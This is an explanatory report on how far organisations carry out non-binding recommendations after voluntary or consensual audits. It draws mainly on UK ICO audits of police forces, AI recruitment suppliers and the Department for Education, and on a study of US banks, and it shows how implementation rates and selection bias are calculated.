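# Do organisations carry out non-binding recommendations after voluntary audits?

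## What voluntary audits and non-binding recommendations are, and how follow-through is counted

A voluntary audit, which regulators also call a consensual audit, is an examination by a public authority, or someone acting for it, that an organisation may refuse. It normally ends in recommendations, which are changes the authority advises but cannot directly order. Organisations accept nearly all of these recommendations but have completed far fewer when someone checks. Early in 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, followed up 359 accepted recommendations and found that organisations had completed 203, according to its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026). The ICO does not split that total between voluntary audits and compulsory ones, which an authority has the legal power to impose.

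Data protection regulators, financial supervisors and safety inspectors have all made non-binding recommendations and later checked what was done about them. Their experience is relevant to artificial intelligence because some developers let outside bodies test their models on similar terms. Frontier AI evaluation tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. Where it is voluntary, the developer agrees to the test, the evaluator reports its findings, and the developer decides what to change, much as a police force does after a consensual data protection audit.

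Data protection audits are only partly comparable to audits of frontier AI developers. Data protection auditors mostly examine procedures and records, which change over months, while an AI developer may have replaced a model before a six-month follow-up is due. The data protection regulator can also resort to enforcing the law. Some consensual audits do cover AI products. *ICO Audit: a year in focus 2022/2023* announced a programme of them for companies that supply or use AI in recruitment, but these audits examine how a company handles personal data and do not test what a frontier model can do.

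### From consent to closure

The ICO has published its procedure step by step, which makes it a convenient model. (The Information Commission took over its functions and existing powers on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

Section 129 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the regulator, the ICO, assess how an organisation handles personal data if the organisation consents. The ICO must tell the organisation the results, but the section does not require the organisation to act on them. Organisations can also request an audit, which is free, according to the ICO's public guide to audits. Organisations that agree to an audit may differ from those that refuse, so figures based only on volunteers may be misleading because of this selection effect.

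Next the auditor and the organisation agree the scope. In its findings from 16 consensual audits of police forces and criminal justice agencies, the ICO (2023) says it chose topics by risk, using cases referred to it, its own intelligence and known problems in the sector, and then agreed the final choice with the organisation. Each audit covered at most three areas, such as staff training or records management. Auditors make recommendations only about the areas they examine, so any later count of follow-through covers only those areas. A force that carried out every recommendation on training might still have had poor information security.

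Auditors then begin fieldwork, reading the organisation's policies and then interviewing staff to find out whether the policies work in practice. The ICO allows no more than three days on site and aims to issue the final report within 30 working days of the fieldwork starting. The report gives each area one of four ratings, from high to very limited assurance, and describes each failing and the risk it poses. It also ranks the recommendations by priority. Urgent recommendations concern a clear and immediate risk to the organisation's ability to comply with the law, while low-priority ones may only involve finishing something the organisation had already planned. The organisation receives the full report, and the ICO publishes an executive summary.

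The organisation must then accept, partially accept or reject each recommendation. Compulsory audits may leave out this step. The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* advises staff who run them to consider whether to remove the column in which an organisation accepts or rejects each item, particularly where enforcement may follow. After a consensual audit, the organisation also completes an action plan stating how and by when it will carry out the recommendations, and who is responsible.

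A follow-up audit is a later review of what the organisation has done about the recommendations. In the police programme, the ICO typically held one six to 12 months after issuing the report. The organisation itself marked each action as complete, in progress or not started, and the ICO asked for supporting documents for the urgent and high-priority actions.

Closure is the authority's decision to stop tracking a recommendation, and it may depend on proof that the work is done. For example, when a compulsory audit finds serious breaches and the ICO agrees to let the organisation fix them without a formal order, auditors review evidence for each recommendation and either confirm that it is complete or explain why the evidence falls short. An authority could also close a recommendation because the organisation reports that it has finished, or because the one scheduled follow-up is over, so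 a closed recommendation may still be unfinished.

### Legal duties and good advice

A recommendation is non-binding if failing to follow it does not in itself break the law, though the conduct it concerns may still be unlawful. Consensual data protection audits assess "good practice", which section 128 of the Data Protection Act 2018 defines as practice the regulator considers desirable, having regard to the interests of the people whose data are involved and of others. The definition includes compliance with data protection law, so an audit report can include both steps the law already requires and steps that are only advisable.

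The police audits contained both. Article 30 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection regulation, requires an organisation to keep a record of its processing activities, which lists the personal data it uses, the purposes, and who receives the data. More than 90% of the audited organisations had no completed record or an inadequate one, and the ICO recommended that they complete it. A force that ignored this advice would still be breaking Article 30, and the regulator could act on that breach. The recommendation is therefore non-binding only in a weak sense, because it restates an existing obligation. A power to fine or issue an order if voluntary action fails is called a backstop power.

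By contrast, the ICO describes written agreements for routine data sharing as good practice. A force could decline to write one without breaking the law, provided it shared the data lawfully. The ICO makes the same distinction in its manual for compulsory audits. If an organisation resists a recommendation or leaves it unresolved, formal action is appropriate only where the item shows a direct infringement of the law, "as opposed to a good practice control measure".

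Many recommendations are neither clearly required by law nor clearly optional. The law may require a result without specifying how to achieve it, and the auditors then recommend one way. For example, police forces must adopt appropriate data protection policies that guide their staff, and the ICO recommended that they analyse which staff need which training. A force that trains its staff well without this analysis has not followed the recommendation but may still have met its legal duty.

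The ICO told police forces that they could reject its lower-priority recommendations and accept the risk, but warned that this could influence any regulatory action after a later data breach. The priority rating measures risk, so it is an imperfect guide to which recommendations restate the law. The ICO's quarterly totals do not separate legal duties from advice, so if half of a set of recommendations is complete, the organisations may have met every legal duty and skipped the advice, or the other way round.

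### Accepting in part and finishing in part

An organisation accepts a recommendation when it says it will act on it, whether or not it later does. It partially accepts one when it agrees to do some of what the auditors recommended, or to reduce the risk in another way. In the police audits, the ICO and the organisation formally documented the alternative.

Implementation refers to what is in place on a stated date. A recommendation is fully implemented if the organisation has done everything recommended and is using the result. It is partially implemented if the organisation has made only some of the recommended change, whether or not it is still working on the rest.

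Suppose that auditors advise two police forces to sign written agreements with all 20 of the bodies with which each regularly shares data. The first force accepts the recommendation in part, agreeing to sign only with the ten bodies that receive the most sensitive records. The second accepts it in full. By the follow-up, the first force has signed the ten agreements it promised, and the second has also signed ten. Both have partially implemented the original recommendation, but measured against their own action plans, the first force's item is complete and the second's is in progress. The ICO's follow-up audits measure progress against the agreed plan, so an action marked complete may be less than the auditors first asked for.

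"In progress" and "partly implemented" also mean different things. An organisation that has booked a consultant to map its data flows can fairly describe the work as in progress, although nothing has changed yet. One that signed ten agreements and then abandoned the job has partly implemented the recommendation, but the work is no longer in progress.

### The arithmetic of follow-through

The implementation rate is the number of fully implemented recommendations as a share of all recommendations made, at a stated date. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that organisations accept, and let *c(t)* be the share of those accepted recommendations that is complete at time *t*. Then:

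implementation rate at time *t* = *a* × *c(t)*

The formula assumes that organisations carry out only what they have accepted, and that "complete" means complete as the auditors recommended.

Take an invented example. Auditors make 100 recommendations and organisations accept 97. At the follow-up 45 of the 97 are complete, 48 are in progress and 4 have not started. An authority could report this record in several ways, all of them correct:

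| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 97 ÷ 100 | 97% |
| Accepted recommendations actioned or under way | (45 + 48) ÷ 97 | 96% |
| Accepted recommendations complete | 45 ÷ 97 | 46% |
| All recommendations complete | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |

Only the last figure is the implementation rate. Multiplying 0.97 by 45/97 gives the same 45%.

The 96% figure adds *p(t)*, the share of accepted recommendations in progress, to *c(t)*, the share completed. It therefore counts every accepted recommendation that has been started, and would still be 96% if organisations had completed one and had 92 in progress. A high figure of this kind is good evidence that organisations have not ignored the audit, but almost no evidence of how much they have finished.

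Acceptance is a poor guide to follow-through for a related reason. Of the 55 recommendations that organisations in the example did not complete, they had accepted 52 and rejected only three. When *a* is close to 100%, the difference between a good record and a bad one comes almost entirely from *c(t)*.

The ICO officially uses the measure that includes unfinished work. Its target is for 80% of accepted recommendations to be "completed or being actioned", and its performance scorecard for 2023/24 used the same wording (ICO, 2024). Under that measure, the ICO reported the 203 complete and 156 unfinished recommendations of early 2026 as a headline figure of 100%. The accompanying text gave the separate numbers, so readers can calculate the completion rate. They can't calculate an exact implementation rate from one quarter's report, because the acceptance figure comes from audits just finished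 and the completion figure from follow-ups to earlier ones. Multiplying the two gives an approximation, probably a fair one while acceptance stays so high.

The implementation rate depends on when it is measured as well as on which items are counted as implemented. If the organisations in the example later finished all 48 items in progress, the rate would rise to 93%, even with the four untouched items left undone, but if they dropped all 48, it would stay at 45%. A single follow-up cannot show which of these happened, and a rate measured after six months is not comparable with one measured after two years. Partial acceptance can also lower the rate. If the organisations had accepted five of the 45 completed items only in part, and carried out only what they had accepted, the strict rate would be 40%.

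Counting recommendations has some faults of its own. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, studied the body that audits Chile's public administration in *Enhancing the Oversight Impact of Chile's Supreme Audit Institution*. The OECD defends the implementation rate as a reasonable proxy because an audited body's response to a report is easier to trace to the auditors than any later improvement in public services. It also lists the measure's drawbacks, which apply to voluntary audits too, although state audits of this sort are not voluntary.

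The follow-through rate ignores how important or difficult each recommendation is. One organisation told the ICO that it had thousands of supplier contracts to update, but that recommendation would count the same as one to add a paragraph to a policy. The quality of the advice also matters, since leaving a poor recommendation undone may do no harm. The OECD also points out that organisations often fix problems during the audit. The auditors then make no recommendation about them, so the rate leaves out these fixes.

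## Which organisations agree to be audited, and on what terms

An implementation rate also omits organisations that refused the audit, because they received no recommendations. This causes the selection effect, since organisations that volunteer may be better run, more closely watched or keener on a public endorsement than those that refuse, and any of these differences could affect how much of the advice they carry out.

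The share of organisations that decline a voluntary audit can be large. In 2010/11, only 19% of private-sector organisations agreed to an audit by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), compared with 71% in the public sector (Young, 2011, *UK ICO Calls for More Privacy Audits*). Christopher Graham, the Information Commissioner at the time, singled out lenders and direct marketing companies, many of which he said were "still resisting our offer".

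The ICO announced in the same week that organisations had acted on more than 90% of its recommendations. That was the record of organisations that had let the auditors in, and the ICO performed only 26 audits that year. It is no evidence of what the reluctant lenders would have done. ("Acted on" may also include work that organisations had started but not finished.)

The gap between the sectors is hard to interpret. There were only 26 audits in the year, so the percentages are probably based on small numbers. Young also notes that the ICO could compel some public bodies to undergo an audit but could only ask private companies. Some public bodies may therefore have agreed because they expected an audit either way. The figures also predate the Data Protection Act 2018, so they can't be used to estimate how many organisations refuse now.

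### How refusals bias the rate

Suppose a regulator offers audits to 100 organisations, of which 40 agree and 60 refuse. The auditors make ten recommendations to each volunteer, 400 in all, and the volunteers complete 240. The regulator reports an implementation rate of 60%.

Now suppose that the 60 refusers, had they agreed, would also have received ten recommendations each but completed only 30% of them, or 180 out of 600. The rate for all 100 organisations would then have been 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. The reported figure is correct for volunteers and 18 percentage points too high for everyone. In general, if each organisation would receive the same number of recommendations:

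bias = share refusing × (volunteers' rate − refusers' rate)

Suppose 40 of 100 organisations agree to be audited and complete 60% of their recommendations, while the 60 that refuse would have completed 30%. If every organisation received ten recommendations, the audited group's rate would overstate the overall rate by 18 percentage points, which is the share that refuse multiplied by the gap between the two rates: 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18. If the refusers are worse run, auditors would probably find more wrong with them, which would increase the bias. With 20 recommendations each instead of ten, the refusers would have completed 360 out of 1,200, and the overall rate would fall from 42% to 37.5%.

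The bias can also make the estimate too low, because some organisations may refuse an audit when they are already well run and see little to gain. If the 60 refusers had each received ten recommendations and completed 80% of them, the overall rate would have been 72% rather than the regulator's 60%.

Nobody observes the refusers' rate, but the share of organisations that agree limits how far wrong the reported figure can be. The lowest possible overall rate assumes that refusers would have completed nothing, and the highest assumes that they would have completed everything. The ICO's old participation figures give very different limits when combined with an invented completion rate of 60%:

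| Share agreeing to an audit | Volunteers' rate (invented) | Lowest possible overall rate | Highest possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (private sector, 2010/11) | 60% | 11% | 92% |
| 71% (public sector, 2010/11) | 60% | 43% | 72% |

When only 19% of organisations take part, the volunteers' record barely narrows the range of what the whole sector might do, but at 71% it is fairly informative, even on the most pessimistic assumption about the rest.

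Refusals also make it risky to compare rates from different years. Suppose the regulator in the example persuades 20 of the refusers to take part the following year. If they complete 30% of their recommendations and the original 40 volunteers again complete 60%, the overall rate drops from 60% to 50%, even though the number of recommendations carried out rises from 240 to 300. A regulator that wants to report a high rate therefore has a reason not to recruit reluctant organisations.

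One remedy would be to impose audits on a random sample of organisations and compare their follow-through with that of the volunteers. The comparison would be imperfect, because organisations may respond differently to audits they did not choose.

### Which banks choose an audit

American banking allows a rough version of that comparison. García Osma and Orozco (2023), in *Voluntary Audit in Small Private Banks*, studied banks that can choose whether to have a full audit of their accounts. More than 55% of small private banks have one, although cheaper alternatives exist. The study examines which banks volunteer, but it does not count recommendations, and the auditors are independent accountants, not a public authority.

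García Osma and Orozco compared banks that chose a full audit with similar banks that chose not to have one, and with banks in states that require an audit whatever a bank's size. They identified those states as the ones where banks had audited accounts more than 98% of the time. The sample covers 1996 to 2018 and consists of private banks with less than $500 million in total assets, at least three years of activity and no enforcement action by a supervisor.

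They expected that banks under stricter supervision would be more likely to volunteer, because supervisors rely on accounting information and an audit might ease their concerns. Outsiders can't see how closely a supervisor watches a particular bank, so the study used two substitutes:

- whether the bank had a national charter. Only a federal agency supervises national banks, while federal and state supervisors take turns to examine state-chartered ones, and earlier research had found the state supervisors more lenient.
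- an index of how lenient each state's supervisor was, which was available up to 2010.

García Osma and Orozco found that stricter supervision made banks more likely to have a voluntary audit, after allowing for differences such as size, capital, bad loans and complexity. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a bank chooses its charter and therefore its supervisor. A cautious bank might choose both a strict supervisor and an audit, even if the supervisor had no influence on the decision to be audited.

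The banks that volunteered were on average larger than the banks without an audit, but they were less profitable and held less regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require against losses. García Osma and Orozco point out that such banks are likely to attract a supervisor's attention. Some therefore probably volunteered because they had weak finances to explain. The sample excludes banks that had already faced enforcement, so it cannot show whether the worst-run banks would also volunteer.

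In other respects the volunteers did better, with fewer problem loans and a lower likelihood of having to correct the financial reports they had filed with regulators. They made fewer corrections even than banks in states with compulsory audits. Both groups had auditors, so having an auditor cannot by itself explain that difference. The volunteers may have been more careful to begin with, though the states could also differ in other ways. If the same holds for data protection, a regulator that made its voluntary audits compulsory should not expect the new participants to match the old ones.

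García Osma and Orozco tried to remove this selection effect by using whether a bank had chosen an audit five years earlier to predict whether it had one now. They assumed that a decision that old would affect present results only by making a present audit more likely. Their findings still held. But a carefully managed bank may stay that way for five years. Both decisions would then reflect its careful management, and the correction would not fully work.

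Banks whose capital ratio falls below 10% have a strong incentive to raise it. In the study, banks in this position that had volunteered for an audit were more likely to do so by selling securities at a profit, which auditors generally accept as a business decision. The study found no significant effect on provisions for bad loans, which auditors do check. An audit may therefore move a problem out of the auditors' view without solving it, which is one reason the audit's scope matters.

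### Negotiating the scope and the published report

An organisation that agrees to an audit may influence what the auditors examine, when they come and how much the public learns, and the ICO's audits of police facial recognition illustrate all three. Police forces use this technology live, comparing passers-by on camera with a watchlist, or retrospectively, comparing stored images with a database.

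The ICO started with South Wales Police and Gwent Police and agreed the scope of the audit with them beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The audit covered whether their use of facial recognition was necessary and proportionate, whether its design met expectations of fairness and accuracy, and whether the whole process complied with data protection law. The ICO (2025) says its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology", so they do not test how often a force's software picks out the wrong person.

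The timing of an audit also affects what the auditors can examine. Leicestershire Police was not using live facial recognition when it was audited, so the auditors looked only at its use of retrospective facial recognition, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Essex Police paused its live deployments before its audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Its participation suggests that organisations aware of possible problems also take part in audits. Pausing was probably a bigger change than most audit recommendations ask for, but an implementation rate would not include it, just as it would not include a fix made during an audit.

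The published summary for South Wales and Gwent listed six recommendations on live use and 11 on retrospective use, with one high-priority recommendation in each group, but did not include their content. Computer Weekly asked the ICO for more detail and received no response on that point. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the forces did what the auditors advised, and must rely on the ICO or the forces to report it.

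The summary also left unanswered some of the larger questions about how the forces use the technology. In December 2023, senior officers from South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police had told a House of Lords committee that they selected people for watchlists by the category of crime attached to their photographs, not by assessing the threat each person posed. Computer Weekly asked the ICO whether South Wales still did this, and the ICO again did not respond.

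The forces gained some good publicity. Chief Superintendent Tim Morgan, of the two forces' joint digital services department, said the scrutiny had put them in "a stronger position than ever before" to show the public that their use of facial recognition was fair and legitimate. The ICO reported a high level of assurance, but cautioned that the audit was a snapshot of two forces, not approval for other forces to use the technology. If organisations value audits as endorsements, those that expect a good result have the most reason to agree to one.

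Publishing audit reports in full probably involves a trade-off. Outsiders could check whether an organisation had carried out the recommendations, but journalists and litigants would also have a list of its failings, so more organisations might refuse to be audited. The regulator would then know more about fewer organisations, and those that agreed could be even less representative of organisations in general.

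Organisations can also cooperate with a regulator without being audited. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reported that the regulator was engaging with 11 major developers of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind many products. It was gathering evidence about their approach to data protection and seeking assurances about how they limit harm. Such contact may well change what a developer does, but an assurance is not an audit recommendation, so nobody can calculate an implementation rate from it.

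### The Metropolitan Police audit

The public can also lose track of a planned audit. In August 2025 the ICO named the Metropolitan Police, Essex and Leicestershire among the forces it would audit next. The Metropolitan Police is the UK's largest force and first deployed facial recognition in August 2016.

By March 2026 the ICO had published its audit summaries for Essex and Leicestershire police. It was auditing West Yorkshire Police and had scheduled Greater Manchester Police for April, but its strategy update did not mention the Metropolitan Police. In a disclosure log entry dated 13 April, the ICO (2026) recorded that it had withheld part of the past year's correspondence with the Metropolitan Police about facial recognition. In August it reported on five other forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes how those forces responded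 to the ICO's advice.

Neither the March update nor the log entry explains the omission. The force may have refused or asked for more time, or the ICO may have changed its plans. A refusal would be a selection effect like the one in the invented example, but a change of plans would be little evidence of whether the force was willing to be audited. The August totals would leave out the force in every case.

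The Metropolitan Police's absence could matter more than that of a typical force. The force was expanding its use of live facial recognition and facing a judicial review of its policy. In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, was given permission to intervene in the case, arguing that the policy fell short of the legal standard. This does not show that the force would have ignored the ICO's advice. But an implementation rate weights each organisation by the number of recommendations it receives, not by the number of people it affects. Adding the country's largest force might change the percentage only slightly, even if its cameras scan far more faces than those of the forces already in the total.

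## Follow-through after data protection audits

The ICO's fullest account of what organisations do after a voluntary audit covers police forces and criminal justice agencies in England and Wales, which the ICO audited between October 2020 and March 2023. When it followed up, typically six to 12 months after each report, more than half of the urgent recommendations the organisations had accepted were still unfinished.

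### What the police forces accepted and finished

The ICO made 1,075 recommendations in 16 audits, an average of 67 each. It rated 89 as urgent and 654 as high priority, so nearly seven in ten were in the top two of its four priority levels. The organisations accepted 83% of the recommendations, partially accepted 14% and rejected 3%. (The underlying counts of 885, 156 and 35 add up to 1,076, so the ICO seems to have miscounted by one.)

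The 156 partial acceptances limited the implementation rate. If every organisation had done exactly what it promised, only the 885 fully accepted recommendations (82% of the total) would have been implemented as the auditors wrote them.

Organisations rarely rejected recommendations, but they were free to reject only those rated medium or low priority. If all 35 rejections came from these 332 recommendations, organisations rejected about one in ten of them.

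There is less evidence from the follow-up stage. The ICO reports nine follow-up audits in its introduction but seven in its account of the results. The seven took place between November 2021 and December 2022, so two more may have come later, but it is unclear whether the percentages include them. Either way, the results leave out at least seven of the 16 audits.

At the follow-up, 55% of the urgent recommendations that organisations had accepted were still in progress, so at most 45% were complete. The ICO does not say how many recommendations this was. If the organisations it revisited had received a proportionate share of the 89 urgent recommendations, they would have had 40 to 50 in total, with 20 to 30 unfinished. A single force with ten unfinished recommendations could then account for more than a third of those outstanding. The 55% figure is good evidence that urgent work often takes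 longer than six months, but a poor estimate of the rate for police forces in general.

Records management had the lowest completion rate of any area, at 48%, so the organisations must have completed more than 48% of the agreed actions overall. They completed at most 45% of the urgent ones. Urgent work was apparently further behind than the rest, which is the opposite of what a priority rating is meant to achieve. Urgent recommendations may involve bigger jobs. The comparison may also be unfair, because the ICO asked for documents to support progress on urgent and high-priority items but only for commentary on the others, so some of the less urgent work may have been less complete than it appeared.

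The ICO also listed the tasks that organisations had often left unfinished. Many of these tasks depended on mapping data flows, which means finding out what personal data each department holds, where it comes from and where it goes.

| Area audited | Common unfinished work | Tasks that depend on mapping data flows |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Record of processing activities; checks that staff have read key policies; risk assessments built into project management; a programme of data protection audits | The record of processing activities |
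| Records management | Record of processing activities; legal grounds for using data; reviews of data quality | The record of processing activities |
| Requests for personal data | Correcting possible inaccuracies in privacy notices | The whole task |
| Data sharing | Making sure written agreements cover all routine sharing | The whole task |
| Training and awareness | Measures of training completion; analysis of which staff need which training | None |
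| Information risk management | Adding risk assessment requirements to all relevant policies | None |
| Breach management and reporting | Policies and guidance on reporting incidents | None |
| Role of the data protection officer | Enough resources for the officer to do the job | None |

An organisation that has not mapped its data cannot complete its record of processing activities. It also cannot be sure that its privacy notices, which tell people how it uses their data, are accurate, or that it has an agreement with everyone who regularly receives the data. One unfinished job could therefore be counted as several unfinished recommendations. An organisation busy with the mapping, the largest task on the list, might look idle until it finishes, when its completion rate might rise sharply.

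The law required some of the unfinished work, including the record of processing activities, and the ICO noted that some data protection officers still lacked the resources to meet legal requirements. The ICO called the delay to urgent work a significant risk and warned that, like rejecting a recommendation, it could count against an organisation after a data breach.

### How a 96% success rate fits with these delays

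The ICO published a much better figure for 2022/23, a year that overlaps with the police follow-ups. It reported that organisations had carried out, or were carrying out, 96% of the recommendations they had accepted.

Both results can be true because the 96% includes unfinished work. If the police forces and agencies had at least started every urgent item they accepted, the ICO could have described the same result as 100%.

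The ICO's headline figure of 100% for early 2026 combined 57% complete and 43% in progress. No such breakdown is available for 2022/23, and the split may have been different.

The two sets of organisations also differ, as the 96% comes from 25 follow-up reviews that were not confined to the police. The ICO completed 71 new audits that year and made just over 1,500 recommendations, or about 21 per audit, less than a third of the average in the police programme. If the organisations it followed up had similarly short lists, they had less to do than the police forces. Organisations accepted or partially accepted over 99% of the 1,500 recommendations. Many of those recommendations were probably too recent for a follow-up, so the 99% and the 96% mostly cover different recommendations.

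Nine of the 71 audits examined how central government bodies shared data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. When the ICO followed up its reviews under this act, it found that in most cases organisations had already implemented most of the recommendations. This suggests better follow-through than on the police forces' urgent items, though the wording is imprecise. It would be true even if the overall completion rate were about 26%, with just over half of the organisations each completing just over half of their recommendations and the others none. The ICO presumably meant something higher. It described the participants as enthusiastic and keen to learn how to improve, so they may not have been typical.

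The ICO also gave examples of what had changed after it audited games companies against its code on children's privacy. Companies had switched off chat, friends lists and push notifications by default for under-18s in the UK. Another change was a privacy checkpoint during development, at which a company could stop a whole game that did not meet the code. Such changes matter more to a child than a revised policy would. But the ICO selected the examples and did not report how many recommendations the companies had carried out.

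### AI tools for recruitment

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO carried out consensual audits of companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. It made 296 recommendations, according to its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The companies accepted 97%, partially accepted 3% (about nine) and rejected none, though the ICO says in its summary that they accepted all of them. The ICO also issued 42 advisory notes, which are not included in the 296.

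The audits went further into the technology than the later ones of police facial recognition, since they covered how companies trained their tools and tested them for accuracy and bias. They did not cover generative AI, such as chatbots. The auditors found several problems that a company could solve only by changing its product or its data:

- Some tools allowed recruiters to filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, the traits on which equality law forbids discrimination.
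- Several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check their tools for bias. The ICO found that the guesses were not accurate enough for this and that companies often had no lawful basis for making them.
- One company said it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile. In practice it kept most of its database indefinitely.

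After the audits, the ICO revisited only organisations with significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance. It reviewed their evidence and confirmed that they had done "work towards implementing" the recommendations. It did not report how many organisations it had revisited or how many recommendations they had completed.

"Work towards" is a low standard. The company with the ever-renewing profiles could have met it by drafting a new retention policy while keeping all the old data, but candidates would be no better off until it deleted their profiles. Candidates would also be no better off if a company had started looking for a lawful way to collect ethnicity data but was still guessing ethnicity from names.

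Returning to the companies with the most serious problems was probably a sensible use of the auditors' time, but it means the finding cannot be applied to the rest. Companies with minor problems might have fixed them within weeks, or done nothing because nobody was coming back to check.

Companies scored the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping to mitigate privacy risks in their tools. This score reflects their opinion of the service, and a company could honestly rate it highly with half its action plan unfinished.

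### Police facial recognition

By August 2026, the audits of police facial recognition had produced figures on how many recommendations forces accepted, but not on how many they carried out. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted or partially accepted all of them. The published total does not separate full from partial acceptance. If the rate of partial acceptance was the same as in the earlier police programme, the forces partially accepted about 15 of the 107.

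The five police forces accepted every recommendation, but Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner for regulatory policy, wrote that their compliance was inconsistent and that "significant improvements are still needed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO found better compliance in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches of stored images. It also described the forces as "willing to engage and make changes". That is encouraging, but it gives outsiders little information beyond the acceptance figure.

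Several of the weaknesses had also appeared in the earlier audits. Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better staff training, and better records of what personal data they use and who they share it with. Training and record-keeping were among the tasks that had stalled in 2021 and 2022, so progress on them may be slow again. The ICO also told forces to make sure that images used in retrospective searches come from appropriate sources, and not to keep those images for too long.

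The recommendation to check systems for accuracy and bias may be the hardest to complete. In December 2025 the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, published a report on the retrospective systems that police use. It found that in limited circumstances the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its search results. A force that buys its software can test it and change how officers use the results, but it may depend on the supplier to correct the algorithm, which could keep the recommendation in progress.

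Some work appears to be under way. In March 2026 the ICO was still in contact with Essex and Leicestershire police as they implemented its recommendations. It was also working with Essex on the accuracy and bias risks that had led the force to pause live deployments. The ICO had not finished auditing West Yorkshire Police or started auditing Greater Manchester Police, so at its usual interval, follow-ups of those two forces would not be due before late 2026. A low completion rate in August would therefore not have been surprising, and the lack of a rate does not suggest that the forces are failing to act.

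The ICO wants every police force that uses facial recognition to follow the recommendations, including forces it has not audited. This could do more good than the five audits, particularly as more forces adopt live facial recognition. But forces outside the programme have not accepted any recommendations or agreed an action plan, and the ICO's totals will not include any recommendations they carry out.

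### Tracing a single organisation

Programme-wide totals cannot show whether organisations later complete unfinished work. That requires following one organisation for several years, and the ICO's notices about individual follow-ups can be very brief. Sheffield City Council agreed to an audit in 2023 of how it handles freedom of information requests, which are requests from the public for information that public bodies hold. The audit used the same method as the ICO's data protection audits. The ICO's *Sheffield City Council Freedom of Information audit report* (2023) lists 13 recommendations, including two urgent and five high priority. The auditors rated the council "reasonable" overall, although 44% of the individual ratings within the audit were "limited" or "very limited".

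Staff across Sheffield City Council had to find the information that people requested but had received little training in managing it, so the auditors proposed separate mandatory training. They also found that major policy announcements had led to surges in requests and then to backlogs, and advised the council to anticipate the demand and publish information in advance. The ICO later followed up the audit, but its notice, *Sheffield City Council*, records only that the follow-up took place. Its notice about a follow-up in Derby, *Derby City Council* (2025), is equally short.

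Much more is known about the Department for Education, because the department published two accounts of its own. Its case shows how long it can take to carry out recommendations when a large organisation has accepted all of them and the regulator has threatened enforcement action. The audit was compulsory, however, so the case does not show how an organisation that volunteered would have behaved.

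The audit could easily have been voluntary. After receiving complaints, the ICO met the department in November 2019 and discussed a consensual audit, according to *ICO Conducts Compulsory Audit of the DfE*, a summary by the law firm Forbes Solicitors. The ICO then decided to use its legal powers because of the amount of data involved and because the data concerned children. The education news outlet Tes reported that the ICO issued a formal notice that December and visited the department's offices in February and March 2020. In its review of 2022/23, the ICO referred to its "voluntary compliance work" with the department, which may describe their cooperation after the audit. The ICO (2022) confirmed that the audit itself was compulsory.

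The auditors found that the department was not prioritising data protection, which had severely affected its ability to comply with the law. They made 139 recommendations, more than 60% of them urgent or high priority, according to the ICO's statement on the outcome. The department accepted all 139. *ICO releases Department of Education audit results*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the ICO said it would monitor progress and take enforcement action if the department did not keep to the schedule.

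In November 2022, more than two and a half years after the audit visits, the department was still working through the recommendations. The ICO noted this in a reprimand, a formal criticism, which it issued because the department had failed to protect a database of learners' records from unauthorised access, not because of slow progress on the audit. The breach was already known by the time of the audit, and the department had extended the audit's scope to help the ICO investigate it.

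The Department for Education's first account, the *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* (October 2023), listed the number of recommendations in each of seven areas. The numbers add up to 138, one fewer than the ICO's total. Governance and accountability had the most, with 38, followed by data sharing with 26 and information risk with 24.

By then the department had made substantial changes. It had set up a data protection office and created a record of its processing activities. It had begun assessing the privacy risks of every proposal to share data with an outside body and publishing a quarterly list of external data shares. It had also removed information from the learners' database where it found no need to keep it. In the last quarter of 2022, a new central team answered every data rights request on time.

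Despite the word "closure" in its title, the document also listed next steps in every area. In June 2025, the Department for Education reported on these steps in its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* (2025), which shows what happened to some of the work that was unfinished in 2023.

| Work | Position in October 2023 | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training in data protection awareness | 35% of staff had completed it | 96.6% completion in the 2024/25 cycle |
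| Schedule for keeping and disposing of records | Publication due in the last quarter of 2023 | Updated, with publication due within a month |
| Retention of back-up data | Under review | Review finished in 2023; any resulting work passed to another project |
| Training modules on data sharing and on retention | Due in 2023 | Dropped, with written guidance for staff instead |
| Clearer privacy information for the public | Under review | Notices simplified in March 2025 |

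Training is the best example of a recommendation that the department carried out slowly. More than three years after the audit, only about a third of staff had taken the awareness course. The department had approved making it compulsory in September 2022, and completion was close to universal by the 2024/25 cycle. The two figures may not cover exactly the same people, since the compulsory course also applies to contractors and temporary staff. A follow-up after six or 12 months would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

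The records schedule, part of the work outstanding in 2023, was still unpublished in June 2025, about 18 months late. The department also abandoned two planned training modules. Written guidance may serve staff just as well, but whether the department fully implemented the ICO's original recommendations on training depends on how they were worded.

In June 2025 the department closed the actions in all seven areas and moved any future work to "business as usual". The records schedule was still unpublished, and the department cited no confirmation from the ICO that the recommendations were complete. Both of its accounts describe progress by area rather than by recommendation, so an implementation rate cannot be calculated even after five years.

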